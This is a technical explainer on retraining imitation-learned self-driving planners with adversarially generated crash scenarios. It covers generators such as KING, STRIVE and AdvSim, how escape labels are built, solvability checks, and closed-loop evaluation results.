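# Fine-tuning imitation-learned driving planners on adversarially generated scenarios

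## What does it mean to retrain a planner on generated crashes?

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the vehicle's future path from what the system perceives. Many planners learn this by imitation. Engineers record a human driver or a trusted driving program, then train a neural network to reproduce the recorded path. The recordings contain a lot of lane-keeping but almost no near-collisions, so researchers generate the missing cases. They take a scene of ordinary traffic, change another car's motion until the planner crashes, and retrain the planner on the altered scene. They hope it will then crash less, including in situations that nobody generated.

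The ego vehicle is the vehicle that the planner under study drives. The adversary is a simulated road user whose motion is chosen to cause a collision or near-collision with the ego vehicle. The generator is the method that produces the adversary's motion.

### What copying teaches, and what it leaves out

The planner in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) takes a stack of top-down images showing the road map, traffic lights, speed limits, intended route, the ego vehicle's position and recent track, and boxes for everything else that moves. It returns a trajectory, which a separate controller turns into steering and acceleration. Other planners start from camera images but produce much the same output. In *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022), the main planner under attack takes a bird's-eye grid of 192 by 192 cells, five to the metre, plus a goal point, and returns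 four waypoints for the ego vehicle to drive through.

Training such a planner means shrinking the distance between its waypoints and the expert's:

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert w - \pi_\omega(o, x_{goal})\rVert_1$$

Here $o$ is the grid, $x_{goal}$ the goal point, $w$ the expert's waypoints, and $\pi_\omega$ the network with adjustable weights $\omega$. The formula has no term for collisions, so it penalizes a waypoint half a metre to the left of the expert's as much as one half a metre to the right, even if there is a truck on the right. The planner learns to avoid trucks only by copying the expert, and only in the kinds of scene where the expert had to avoid them.

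Those scenes are scarce. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, ran an automatic search for unusual situations over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers passed roughly 30% of that, which leaves 0.03%. This is a share of miles, and it includes construction zones and furniture on the road as well as cars cutting in, so near-collisions alone are probably rarer still. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, cite it as the share of driving time that safety-critical interactions take up, which is more than the count supports. Actual collisions can be missing altogether. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, report that there are none in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded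 drives that several of these studies use. Bansal and colleagues had 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, with no real collisions. They concluded that collision avoidance learned from such data stays implicit and generalizes badly.

Rarity is half of the trouble. The other half arises even in quiet traffic, because a planner that drives has to live with its own small errors. It drifts a little from where the expert would have been, sees a slightly unfamiliar scene, errs a little more, and ends up in states that the expert never visited. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a recent textbook treatment, calls this covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in training and those in use. The standard worst-case result appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

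$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

$J$ is the total cost of a drive of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the copy, and $\epsilon$ is the probability that the copy departs from the expert's action in states the expert visits. A 20-second drive with four decisions a second has $T = 80$. If $\epsilon = 0.001$ and the copy recovers from each error at once, the extra cost is about $T\epsilon$, or 0.08. The bound allows an extra cost of up to $T^2\epsilon$, or 6.4. Steering is continuous, so counting actions as right or wrong describes it only roughly, and most drives cost far less than the worst case. Still, the quadratic growth explains why a low error on recordings guarantees little about how well the copy will drive.

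Both papers offer ways to teach a planner to recover from its own drift. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert what it would have done in every state the learner reached, and retrains the learner with those answers added to the data. Bansal and colleagues shifted the recorded ego vehicle by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original track. They also added a penalty for overlapping with other road users. Neither method makes other vehicles behave in new ways, so an ego vehicle that has not drifted can still meet a manoeuvre that was not in its training data.

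### A cut-in, from log to retrained response

This section uses cut-ins as its running example because Hanselmann and colleagues, Seyam and colleagues, and others all found that their generators produced them. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

In the original log, the ego vehicle travels at 15 metres per second. A second car drives slightly ahead in the neighbouring lane at the same speed, and both stay in their lanes until the clip ends. An imitation-learned planner trained on this clip learns only to hold its speed beside a car doing the same.

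The generator now alters the second car's path so that the car crosses the lane marking and slows to 9 metres per second, 12 metres in front of the ego vehicle. The planner's training data contains hardly any examples of a gap closing like this, and the planner keeps the ego vehicle at 15 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 6 metres every second, so the cars collide after two seconds.

This scenario is solvable, meaning that some ego trajectory avoids the collision. If the ego vehicle takes one second to react, the gap shrinks by 6 metres. The vehicle then has to lose 6 metres per second of speed within the remaining 6 metres, which takes a deceleration of $6^2/(2 \times 6) = 3$ metres per second squared, well within what brakes can do. Had the adversary pulled in only 6 metres ahead, the gap would have closed before the brakes took hold, and there would have been nothing useful to learn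 unless the ego vehicle had room to swerve. Rempe and colleagues discard a scenario if their search finds no way to avoid the collision.

The braking trajectory becomes the escape label, the path that the planner is trained to copy in this scene. After retraining, a planner like the one in *KING* should place its four waypoints closer together when it sees the neighbour's front corner cross the marking, so that the controller brakes. It should also do this when a van cuts in from the other side at a different speed, but keep its waypoints unchanged when the neighbour stays in lane, as in the original log. Training the planner only to copy this one label does not guarantee either of these last two behaviours.

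### Open loop, closed loop, log replay

The retrained planner is hard to test in open-loop evaluation, where a program compares the path the planner proposes at each moment with the recording, but the proposal never moves the car. A planner could repeatedly propose driving into the car that cuts in, and each new frame would still put the ego vehicle where the recording had it. In adversarial clips, the reference path may also still come from the original log, whose driver never faced a cut-in. A planner that brakes for the cut-in then scores as less accurate. Seyam and colleagues encountered this scoring problem when they tested planners that had learned to react.

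In closed-loop evaluation the planner's output moves the ego vehicle in simulation, so a late brake at one step means a shorter gap at the next. Under log replay, the other cars repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) runs its traffic this way. The motion is realistic because real drivers produced it, but those drivers were responding to a different ego vehicle. When the retrained planner brakes for the cut-in, a replayed car behind may hit it. *NuPlan* (2021), the proposal for a large planning benchmark, cites earlier work which found that most interventions in closed-loop simulation came from other cars failing to react to the ego vehicle.

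The alternative is to give the other cars a driving model so that they respond, but the result then depends on that model. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which reports the benchmark's later results, a simple rule-based planner had the best closed-loop scores. According to the paper, the simulated traffic followed a similar rule, which may have favoured this planner.

An improvement in open-loop tests is weak evidence that a planner will crash less, because open-loop and closed-loop results often disagree. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores the planner in states the expert reached, while a closed-loop test scores it in states its own driving leads to. *Towards learning-based planning* reports that learned planners excel in open-loop tests but struggle in closed-loop ones, and *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based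 Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) finds that open-loop success partly comes at the expense of closed-loop driving. In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), reinforcement learning slightly raised the open-loop score of a planner called Qwen-Drive, but in closed loop with reactive traffic it lowered the planner's score from 0.766 to 0.408 and raised its collisions from 13 to 57.

Collision rate usually means the share of test episodes in which the ego vehicle collides. Hanselmann and colleagues also use it for the share of routes on which their generator caused a crash, so a higher rate means a more effective generator. The denominator also varies. On nuScenes, Seyam and colleagues report a collision rate of 0.094% for the planner SparseDrive when they average over timesteps, but 1.60%, about seventeen times as high, when any collision within three seconds counts against the whole sample.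 Collision rates from two studies are therefore seldom comparable without checking how each was calculated.

"Closed loop" has a second meaning, which concerns training rather than testing. Closed-loop adversarial training generates new adversarial scenarios against the current policy (the planner as it stands at that point in training) throughout training. With a fixed set, the planner keeps meeting the same cut-in long after it has learned to brake for it. In closed-loop adversarial training, the generator accounts for the new braking and searches for a scenario that still causes a crash, perhaps a later or sharper cut-in. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares the two and calls the fixed set "open-loop", although every policy in the comparison was tested in closed loop. In *KING*, the ego vehicle reacts while the generator searches for a crash, but the fine-tuning uses a fixed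 set of scenarios.

### Three procedures that all go by the name of retraining

The most direct procedure is fine-tuning by imitation, which continues the original training on new examples. Hanselmann and colleagues used an expert program, which had access to information the planner lacks, to drive through each solvable scenario. They then trained the planner on a mix of the expert's paths and ordinary driving, using the same loss as before. Seyam and colleagues instead computed the collision-avoiding paths geometrically. *CriticalScenes* (2026) applies the same idea to photorealistic scenes, pairing each collision course with a demonstration of how to avoid it.

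Training on a stored escape keeps an old weakness of imitation learning, which is that the labels cover only the states the demonstration passed through. In the cut-in, the label shows what to do if the ego vehicle starts braking on time. A planner that starts half a second late ends up in a state that the escape never passed through, and it has no label for that state unless somebody generates one. DAgger would query the expert again at that point.

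Reinforcement learning doesn't require a label showing how to escape a crash. Zhang and colleagues rewarded their policy for progress toward its destination and penalized it for each collision. In the cut-in, such a policy crashes, tries again, and gradually settles on actions that score better, so it gets practice in the states that its own late braking leads to. They trained the policy from scratch, so "retraining" is a loose term for what they did. If training on the generated scenarios improves the policy, that is evidence that the scenarios contain something worth learning, but it doesn't show whether a planner can learn the same thing by copying one escape per scene. Zhang and colleagues describe their framework as compatible with imitation learning, but they tested it only with reinforcement learning.

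Rempe and colleagues retuned a rule-based planner without training a neural network. The planner's hand-written rules have a few adjustable settings, such as maximum speed, maximum acceleration and how it estimates collision probability. They tried combinations of settings in simulation and kept the one with the fewest collisions. For the cut-in, this might mean a lower top speed, which would then apply in every scene. No setting could have made the planner swerve into the next lane, because it had no rule for changing lanes. An imitation-learned planner has millions of adjustable weights, so retraining can in principle teach it to brake for the cut-in without changing the rest of its driving. Retraining can also change its driving in ways nobody intended. Rule-based results apply to imitation-learned planners least well of the three, but they are useful for showing how the demands of adversarial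 and ordinary traffic conflict.

### What a claim of success has to show

Whichever procedure a study uses, a lower crash count on the training scenarios proves very little. The study first needs to show fewer crashes in new adversarial scenarios. Even these can make the planner look better than it is if the adversary's path is fixed in advance. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own test: a planner that has only become a little slower may arrive after the scripted cut-in is over, without having learned to handle cut-ins. A harder test is the re-attack, in which the researchers rerun the generator against the retrained planner.

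The planner must also crash no more often than it did before retraining in recorded traffic, where cars cut in at the distances and speeds that human drivers choose. A planner that learns to brake sharply whenever a neighbouring car drifts toward the lane marking could avoid every generated cut-in but get hit from behind on an ordinary motorway.

Retraining must also preserve how well the planner drives in ordinary traffic, including its progress along the route, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. A planner could avoid every cut-in by never driving alongside another vehicle, but then it couldn't overtake a lorry.

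## How does a generated crash become a training example?

Hanselmann and colleagues generate crashes, keep the solvable ones, record how the expert program avoids them, and fine-tune the planner on a mix of these recordings and ordinary driving. Later methods mostly keep this order but differ in how they search for crashes, where the examples of avoiding them come from, and how much ordinary driving they mix in.

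### Finding the crash

The search starts from harmless traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues set up 20-second drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to four other cars on routes that pass close to the ego vehicle's. At each of 80 time steps, every one of these cars has two adjustable numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. A scene with four adversaries therefore has 640 of them, and their method, KING, looks for the values that minimize a cost:

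$$\mathcal{C} = \phi_{col}^{ego} + \lambda\,\phi_{col}^{adv} + \gamma\,\phi_{dev}^{adv}, \qquad \phi_{col}^{ego} = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} d(s_t^0, s_t^i)$$

The first term is the distance $d$ between the ego vehicle (number 0) and adversary $i$, averaged over the drive. Only the closest adversary counts, so the search does not pull all four cars toward the ego vehicle. The second term falls as the two closest adversaries move apart, up to a safety margin. The third rises as an adversary approaches the edge of the road. $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ weight these two penalties. Without the penalties, the search could produce a crash by sending a car across the pavement or through another car. A run succeeds only if the ego vehicle collides before any adversary leaves the road or hits another adversary.

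To lower the cost, the search calculates how each control changes the distances later on. It uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, and calculates its next position, heading and speed from the current ones and the two controls. The formulas are smooth, so the chain rule gives the effect of an early action on a late position. In the invented cut-in, suppose the adversary brakes by an extra 1 metre per second squared during one quarter-second step. It loses 0.25 metres per second of speed, and two seconds later it is half a metre further back than it would have been. The gradient measures how the cost changes with each of the 640 numbers, and the search uses it to adjust them all together.

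At every iteration, the ego vehicle drives through the altered scene and reacts to it. An exact gradient would include how that reaction changes with the adversary's path, but Hanselmann and colleagues leave this part out, which saves a lot of computation. With 180 seconds of computing per route, their approximate gradient found crashes in 82.5% of scenes, compared with 75.8% for the exact gradient and 68.3% for the best search without gradients. The approximate gradient also works when the planner's camera images come from a graphics engine that gradients cannot pass through. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the missing part matters more once a planner is hard to crash. If so, a re-attack with KING could miss some remaining crashes.

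A "generated crash" in a training set may be a near miss. Some generators don't run the planner when they create a scene. *CriticalScenes* times the threatening vehicle to meet the ego vehicle on its recorded path, so the crash is certain only if the ego vehicle repeats the log. Seyam and colleagues do attack a particular planner, using a stand-in that takes less compute, but the real planner sometimes avoids the crash. DiffusionDrive, one of the two planners they attacked, hit the adversary in 26 of its 50 finished scenes. They also trained on the other 24, because the escape trajectory used as the label still passes the adversary at a greater distance than the planner did.

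### Could the ego vehicle have escaped?

An imitation-learned planner learns by copying example driving, and a scene where a crash is unavoidable offers no good example. Rempe and colleagues describe such a scene, in which several cars squeeze the ego vehicle from different sides. If the expert's failed attempt went into the training set, the planner would learn to reproduce a path that ends in a crash. Labeling the scene with hard braking would at least soften the impact, but a collision rate counts slow and fast crashes the same. Researchers usually discard these scenes, which requires a way to recognize them.

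Hanselmann and colleagues test whether each crash was avoidable by having the expert program drive the same scenario. The expert follows hand-written rules and uses extra information from the simulator to forecast accurately where the adversaries will go. It fails in around 20% of the scenarios, which are discarded. The paper describes these as having no feasible alternative trajectory, but the test can't establish that. The same expert collides on 3.66% of a set of hand-written junction routes, so some of the discarded scenarios may have had an escape that its rules could not produce.

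Rempe and colleagues' generator, STRIVE, uses the same method to create a crash and to look for an escape, meaning a path that would let the ego vehicle avoid the crash. STRIVE represents each vehicle's future as a short list of numbers, which a neural network trained on recorded traffic turns into a path. A first optimization changes the other vehicles' numbers until one of those vehicles hits the ego vehicle. A second optimization keeps those vehicles as close as it can to their crash-causing paths and changes the ego vehicle's numbers. It penalizes collisions, leaving the road, and paths to which the network assigns low probability. It also covers eight seconds of the ego vehicle's path, although the generated part of the scene lasts six, to avoid escapes that lead straight into another crash. It found an escape in 86.8% of the crashes generated against the researchers' rule-based planner,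 and in 82.4% of those against an ego vehicle that replayed its recorded path.

Crashes from behind were the hardest to solve. They often happen because a following driver fails to brake, and the ego vehicle can do little about that. Rempe and colleagues left such crashes out when they retuned their planner, and *CriticalScenes* excludes most rear-end configurations from the start.

Seyam and colleagues' solver holds the attacker's path fixed and tries different combinations of braking, accelerating and steering for the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle must stay on the road, avoid everyone else, keep to its route and, after a reaction delay of one second, clear the attacker by 4 metres. The solver rejects 15% of attacks.

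Requiring a 4-metre gap triples the braking needed in the cut-in example. After its one-second delay, the ego vehicle had 6 metres left and needed to brake at 3 metres per second squared to avoid contact. If it must also keep the gap, it has only 2 metres to lose the same 6 metres per second, which takes $6^2/(2 \times 2) = 9$ metres per second squared. That is close to the limit of tyres on a dry road. The 4-metre rule would therefore probably reject this scene unless the ego vehicle had room to swerve, although a check that only forbids contact would accept it.

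A check's rejection rate also depends on the crashes it is given, so the rates of roughly 20%, 13% and 15% can't be used to rank the checks. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) ran one check on crashes generated from three sets of written descriptions. The check rejected 42% of the crashes based on accident reports, 9% of those based on short prompts and 16% of those based on longer, purpose-written prompts. Rempe and colleagues found a similar difference between STRIVE and a simpler generator that had no learned model of traffic. On 139 starting scenes where both caused a crash, the second optimization solved 83.5% of STRIVE's crashes and 73.4% of the simpler generator's.

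### Escapes that depend on hindsight

A scene can pass all these checks and still produce a bad label because the evasive maneuver starts too early. This can happen with both methods, since STRIVE's second optimization uses the adversary's complete path, including the part that has not happened yet, and KING's expert forecasts with information the planner will never have.

Suppose the label for the cut-in is an escape in which the car starts braking half a second before the neighbour moves. At that moment the planner's input is the same as in the original log, a car going straight in the next lane, but the log's label is steady speed and the escape's label is braking. When labels for the same input conflict, an L1 loss (the sum of absolute differences, used in *KING*) is smallest at their median. The planner therefore minimizes the loss by keeping a steady speed until the neighbour moves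 if steady-speed examples are the majority, and by braking beside every neighbour if braking examples are. A real network may blend the two responses, but either way it has not learned to recognize a cut-in.

The one-second delay in Seyam and colleagues' check reduces this problem. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the restriction into the scenario's definition. Each scenario is a set of formal rules, and every rule specifies which vehicle it may change and which vehicles' motion it may use. The program first solves for an attack on an ego vehicle that does not react. It then fixes the attacker's path and solves for the ego vehicle's response, which may depend on the attacker only from the start of the attack onward. In one cut-in, the ego vehicle keeps its original motion until just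 after the attack begins and then brakes at 2.8 metres per second squared.

The order of the two steps matters too. When Zeng and colleagues used a single objective to move both vehicles, the part that kept the ego vehicle safe prevented the attack by pushing the attacker away. When they separated the two vehicles' rules but still optimized the attack against a responding ego vehicle, the attacker kept adjusting to the response until it cut in and braked to a standstill. An ego vehicle that had not reacted would have hit it, although the specification required only an unsafe gap.

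### Which escape should the planner copy?

The ego vehicle can often avoid a generated crash in more than one way. The solver of Seyam and colleagues usually finds several manoeuvres that work, such as braking, holding speed, swerving or accelerating past the adversary, and keeps the one with the largest clearance. *CriticalScenes* uses two templates. In one, a path-search algorithm called Hybrid A\* steers the ego vehicle off its route about 25 metres before the conflict and back onto it afterwards. In the other, the ego vehicle stays on its recorded route and brakes. Stopping would not avoid a collision with a vehicle approaching head-on, so in that case the method requires a steering escape and rejects the scene if it finds none.

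Seyam and colleagues tested how much the choice of label matters by changing only the label. They retrained DiffusionDrive on scripted scenes in which a stationary or oncoming vehicle blocks the ego vehicle's route. DiffusionDrive is an imitation-learned planner that works from camera images, scores several candidate trajectories and drives the best one. One set of labels came from a diffusion-based expert, which draws candidate paths from a generative model of recorded driving and refines them. Another applied maximum braking in every scene, and a third came from the geometric solver. They measured collisions on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that re-creates recorded scenes as camera images with another vehicle on a collision course, and on Challenger, an open-loop set of adversarial clips.

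| Escape label | NeuroNCAP collision rate (closed loop) | Challenger collision rate (open loop) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | 37.5% | 1.67% |
| Diffusion-based expert | 34.3% | 0.78% |
| Always brake | 33.1% | 1.32% |
| Solved escape | 30.8% | 1.00% |

Always braking did better in closed loop than the more elaborate diffusion-based expert and came within 2.3 points of the solved escapes. Seyam and colleagues explain that the scenes have a single adversary and no cross traffic, so stopping usually prevents the collision. The result would probably differ at a busy junction, where an ego vehicle that stops halfway across may be hit from the side. The gaps between the labels' scores are also small for an experiment with three training runs per label, given that the standard deviation across runs was 1.5 points with the diffusion-based expert.

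The ranking is different on Challenger, where the diffusion-based expert scores best. The Challenger clips require the planner to get past the adversary, which a planner trained only to stop has not learned to do. Because Challenger is an open-loop test, the closed-loop column better shows whether retraining prevented crashes.

For DiffusionDrive, changing the scenes reduced collisions more than changing the labels did. Replacing the diffusion-based expert's labels with solved escapes lowered the collision rate by 3.5 points. Keeping the solved escapes but replacing the scripted scenes with ones generated against DiffusionDrive lowered it by another 11.6 points, to 19.2%. However, Seyam and colleagues compare the labels only on the scripted scenes, so it is unclear how well plain braking would have done on the harder, generated scenes.

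Zeng and colleagues reach a different conclusion about what drives the gain. Fine-tuning on their scenarios lowered a learned planner's failure rate on critical scenes, but the size of the improvement depended on the time headway the label required, not on the generator. Time headway is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the ego vehicle's speed, so at 15 metres per second a headway of two seconds means a gap of 30 metres. A planner trained on labels with long headways could crash less simply because it leaves more room everywhere. This would make it safer, but a much simpler rule could do the same, and the larger gaps may slow the vehicle in dense traffic. The two findings are compatible because Seyam and colleagues varied the kind of escape, while Zeng and colleagues varied how much room it leaves.

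### Mixing in ordinary driving and updating the weights

With the labels in place, Hanselmann and colleagues train on the union of the critical data $\mathcal{D}_{crit}$ and the regular data $\mathcal{D}_{reg}$:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\,x_{goal},\,w)\,\sim\,\mathcal{D}_{crit}\cup\mathcal{D}_{reg}}\; \lVert w - \pi_\omega(o, x_{goal})\rVert_1$$

Fine-tuning changes only the data, so the loss still has no term for collisions. It penalizes a planner that avoids the adversary by swerving when the expert braked, but barely penalizes one that brakes almost exactly as the expert did and stops half a metre too late to avoid a collision.

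The regular data are meant to preserve ordinary driving. When Hanselmann and colleagues fine-tuned the planner on critical data alone, it avoided just as many held-out generated crashes but completed less of its routes through busy junctions.

How strongly the new scenes count depends on their share of the training samples. Seyam and colleagues had only 50 scenes per planner and repeated each of them eight times, which brought the generated share to about 13.6%. If $G$ is the number of generated samples before repetition and $R$ the number of ordinary ones, then

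$$\frac{8G}{8G + R} = 0.136, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{G}{R} = \frac{0.136}{8 \times 0.864} \approx 0.020.$$

Without repetition, the generated scenes would have made up about 1.9% of the samples. Repeating a sample eight times has much the same effect as multiplying its loss by eight. This gives the escapes more weight, but the planner still trains on only 50 different generated scenes. Training ran for 30 epochs (complete passes through the data), so the planner was trained on each of these scenes 240 times and could easily have memorized them.

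*CriticalScenes* uses a much larger share of generated data, about 48% (3,789 generated frames and 4,031 real ones). Fine-tuning was planned for five epochs, but the closed-loop results of one planner, SparseDrive, peaked after the second and then got worse. The high share of generated data may be one reason, although the experiment did not vary it. The results reported for SparseDrive come from the second epoch. If the same test scenes were used to choose that epoch and to measure the improvement, the measured improvement is somewhat too high.

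The final step changes usually only some of the network's weights. Seyam and colleagues froze the layers that turn camera images into a description of the scene and trained only layers in the planning head, which turns that description into a trajectory. They had found that DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in about 96% of its collisions, so better detection could have prevented few of them. Freezing also stops the perception layers from adapting to the look of generated video.

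A planner's design can make an escape hard to learn. SparseDrive builds its plans from a fixed set of 18 typical trajectories, six each for turning left, going straight and turning right. These reflect ordinary driving, so there may be none that resembles an emergency swerve. *CriticalScenes* takes the part of each escape where the ego vehicle is furthest from its original route, sorts these parts by driving instruction and clusters them into three evasive trajectories per instruction. Adding these brings the set to 27 and gives the planner swerves it can learn to select during fine-tuning.

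### Learning from crashes without copying an escape

Wang and colleagues avoid the labelling problem with SafeFusion, a training method that needs no demonstration of how to escape the crash. The planner learns to predict how safe each of many possible trajectories would be.

The crashes come from written descriptions. The language model GPT-4o converts each description into a structured list of vehicles, positions, speeds and actions, and a second model places the vehicles on a real road map and generates their motion. Of 53,510 scenes produced this way, 2,268 contained a collision between vehicles that kept roughly to their lanes. A solvability check and a manual review left 1,902, of which 1,702 were used for training and 200 for testing. The process does not target a particular planner, so the scenes are dangerous in general rather than selected to expose the weaknesses of the planner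 under study.

To build the list of possible trajectories, Wang and colleagues clustered 700,000 four-second trajectories from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving, into a fixed vocabulary. In every training scene, a simulator then drives the ego vehicle along each trajectory in the vocabulary and scores the outcome for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort, progress and similar measures. The solvability check uses the same simulator and discards a scene if every trajectory ends in a collision. The network learns to predict the scores by minimizing

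$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{m,i}\left[\hat{S}_i^m \log S_i^m + (1-\hat{S}_i^m)\log(1-S_i^m)\right]$$

where $\hat{S}_i^m$ is the simulator's score for trajectory $i$ on measure $m$, and $S_i^m$ is the network's prediction. On the road, the predicted scores guide the choice of trajectory.

In the cut-in, a single escape label would give the planner one braking path to copy. SafeFusion also gives it the results of holding speed, braking too gently and moving into the next lane. Paths that end in a crash become useful training data, and a small deviation toward a truck can have a very different score from an equally small one away from it. This requires many simulations, in which the other vehicles keep to fixed paths whatever the ego vehicle does. The planner also still relies partly on imitation, because its vocabulary consists of human driving. It cannot choose an emergency manoeuvre that is missing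 from the recordings or was lost when clustering averaged similar paths together.

Wang and colleagues started from a planner that combined imitation with simulator scores. They removed the imitation part and then added the crash data. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Training | At-fault collision score, crash scenes | Comfort, crash scenes | Overall, crash scenes | Overall, ordinary scenes |
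|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation and simulator scores | 0.480 | 0.375 | 0.266 | 0.831 |
| Simulator scores only | 0.530 | 0.140 | 0.336 | 0.833 |
| Simulator scores and crash data (SafeFusion) | 0.625 | 0.175 | 0.415 | 0.832 |

The paper's headline improvement of 56% compares the first row with the last. Almost half of that gain, 0.070 out of 0.149, came from dropping imitation, before the planner was trained on any generated crashes. The crash data added the remaining 0.079. PlanTF, a planner trained purely by imitation, scored only 0.147 on the same scenes, though it differs from SafeFusion in more than its training method. Comfort in the crash scenes fell sharply when imitation was dropped, which is an acceptable drawback if the discomfort comes from necessary emergency braking.

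An at-fault collision score of 0.625 is still low, because every test scene had passed the solvability check, which means the vocabulary contained at least one trajectory that avoided the crash. The planner often failed to pick one.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of crash data, which neither Seyam and colleagues nor *CriticalScenes* did. Their main result used ten batches of ordinary data for each batch of crash data, a crash share of about 9%. Raising the share to one batch in six left the crash-scene score almost unchanged at 0.411 but lowered the ordinary-scene score to 0.802, mostly because the planner made less progress. Lowering it to one in sixteen gave 0.404 on crash scenes and 0.835 on ordinary ones. Simply merging the two datasets gave 0.346 on crash scenes, lower than any of these. The best share may differ for an imitation-learned planner, since a planner that copies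 one path per scene gets much less information from each crash.

Fine-tuning also raised the planner's overall score from 0.264 to 0.400 on recorded traffic scenes where the original planner had collided or come too close to a collision. Most of that gain came from larger safety margins, as the at-fault collision score rose only from 0.631 to 0.690. Because Wang and colleagues picked these scenes for the original planner's failures, another planner of equal overall quality but with different weaknesses would also have scored higher on them.

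## Did the first retrained imitation planners crash less?

Two early experiments, AdvSim in 2021 and KING in 2022, found that planners crashed less after retraining on generated scenarios. Each experiment also retrained the same planner without generated scenarios as a control, and this produced more than half of the improvement on the adversarial scenes. The strongest evidence for using generated scenarios comes from a separate KING test on junction scenarios that were not designed to make the planner crash. Retraining on generated scenarios cut crashes in that test by about half, while the control did not improve.

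### AdvSim used the recorded human path as the escape label

In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) attacked four driving systems that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They picked six-second scenes in which the ego vehicle had to deal with a lot of traffic from 5,000 recorded drives in North American cities, with 3,953 scenes for training and 409 for testing. In each scene, a search changed one nearby vehicle's starting state, acceleration and steering, and altered the LiDAR data to match. It tried 75 versions and kept the one that did most to make the planner collide and stray from the human driver's path.

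The test was open-loop. Each system received one second of sensor data and planned the next five seconds. A program then moved the ego vehicle along that plan and the other vehicles along theirs, and checked for collisions. Unlike on the road, the planner could not revise its plan when the adversary did something new.

The escape labels required no extra work, because the search rejected any adversary path that touched the human driver's recorded path. The recorded path therefore stayed free of collisions in every altered scene, and Wang and colleagues kept it as the label. This makes every scenario solvable but excludes some of the most useful ones. In the invented cut-in, the ego vehicle's recorded path holds 15 metres per second and hits the slower car after two seconds, so AdvSim would reject the scene. It would accept a car that pulls in 12 metres ahead at 14 metres per second, because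 the gap is still 7 metres after five seconds, and the planner would be trained to keep its speed.

A planner that ignored the adversary and followed the human driver's recorded path would never collide in these scenes. The crashes that AdvSim finds happen when the altered vehicle causes the planner to leave that path and hit someone else. In one example, a planner called P3 changes lanes to avoid a reversing bus, and another car hits it from behind. After retraining, it passes the bus smoothly and returns to its lane. This is an improvement, but it is a different skill from braking for a car that would otherwise hit you.

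### Most of P3's improvement came without generated scenes

In AdvSim, Wang and colleagues report retraining results for two planners, P3 and PLT. P3 predicts which parts of the road other road users will occupy and chooses a low-cost trajectory, with a higher cost for driving into occupied space. PLT combines several hand-designed safety costs using learned weights. The paper does not state the loss used in retraining, but it refers to P3's training cost as a max-margin loss, which pushes the cost of the human's path below the cost of the alternatives. Both planners learn from human driving, but their costs also explicitly discourage collisions, unlike the training of a planner that only copies waypoints. The paper gives no retraining result for the one pure imitation planner among the four, which collided in 20.4% of the original scenes and 25.2% of the adversarial ones. AdvSim is therefore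 only indirect evidence about imitation-learned planners.

P3 first trained for 80,000 steps on all the training logs. It then trained for up to 10,000 more on generated scenes or, in the control, on challenging recorded scenes. The recorded scenes came from logs P3 had already trained on, so the control mainly gave them more weight in training rather than adding new data.

| P3's extra training | Test scenes | Collision rate | Distance from human path at 5 s (m) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
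|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 8.5% | 4.74 | 3.09 | 1.79 |
| None | Adversarial | 32.0% | 6.63 | 3.18 | 2.18 |
| Hard recorded scenes | Original | 7.0% | 4.88 | 3.28 | 1.81 |
| Hard recorded scenes | Adversarial | 21.1% | 5.98 | 3.33 | 2.08 |
| Generated scenes | Original | 7.3% | 4.76 | 3.29 | 1.75 |
| Generated scenes | Adversarial | 17.7% | 5.72 | 3.31 | 2.04 |

Training on generated scenes lowered the collision rate on adversarial scenes by 14.3 percentage points. Training on hard recorded scenes, which the researchers already had, lowered it by 10.9 points, about three quarters as much. The 3.4-point difference amounts to about 14 of the 409 test scenes.

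On the original scenes, the two kinds of extra training reduced collisions by about the same amount. P3 collided in about 35 scenes before retraining, 30 after training on generated scenes and 29 after training on hard recorded ones. Jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) fell slightly after training on generated scenes. Lateral acceleration rose by about 6% in both retrained versions, so the generated scenes were not the reason. Passengers would feel slightly harder cornering or swerving.

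### Scenes made for other systems were often easier

A retrained planner might only have learned to handle scenes tailored to its own weaknesses. To check, Wang and colleagues tested the retrained P3 and PLT on scenes their search had generated against each of the four systems, including the pure imitation planner and NMP, which predicts a cost map directly from sensor data. The figures are collision rates over five seconds.

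| Planner tested | Scenes made for the imitation planner | Scenes made for NMP | Scenes made for PLT | Scenes made for P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLT, original | 9.5% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 22.2% |
| PLT, retrained | 7.3% | 12.9% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
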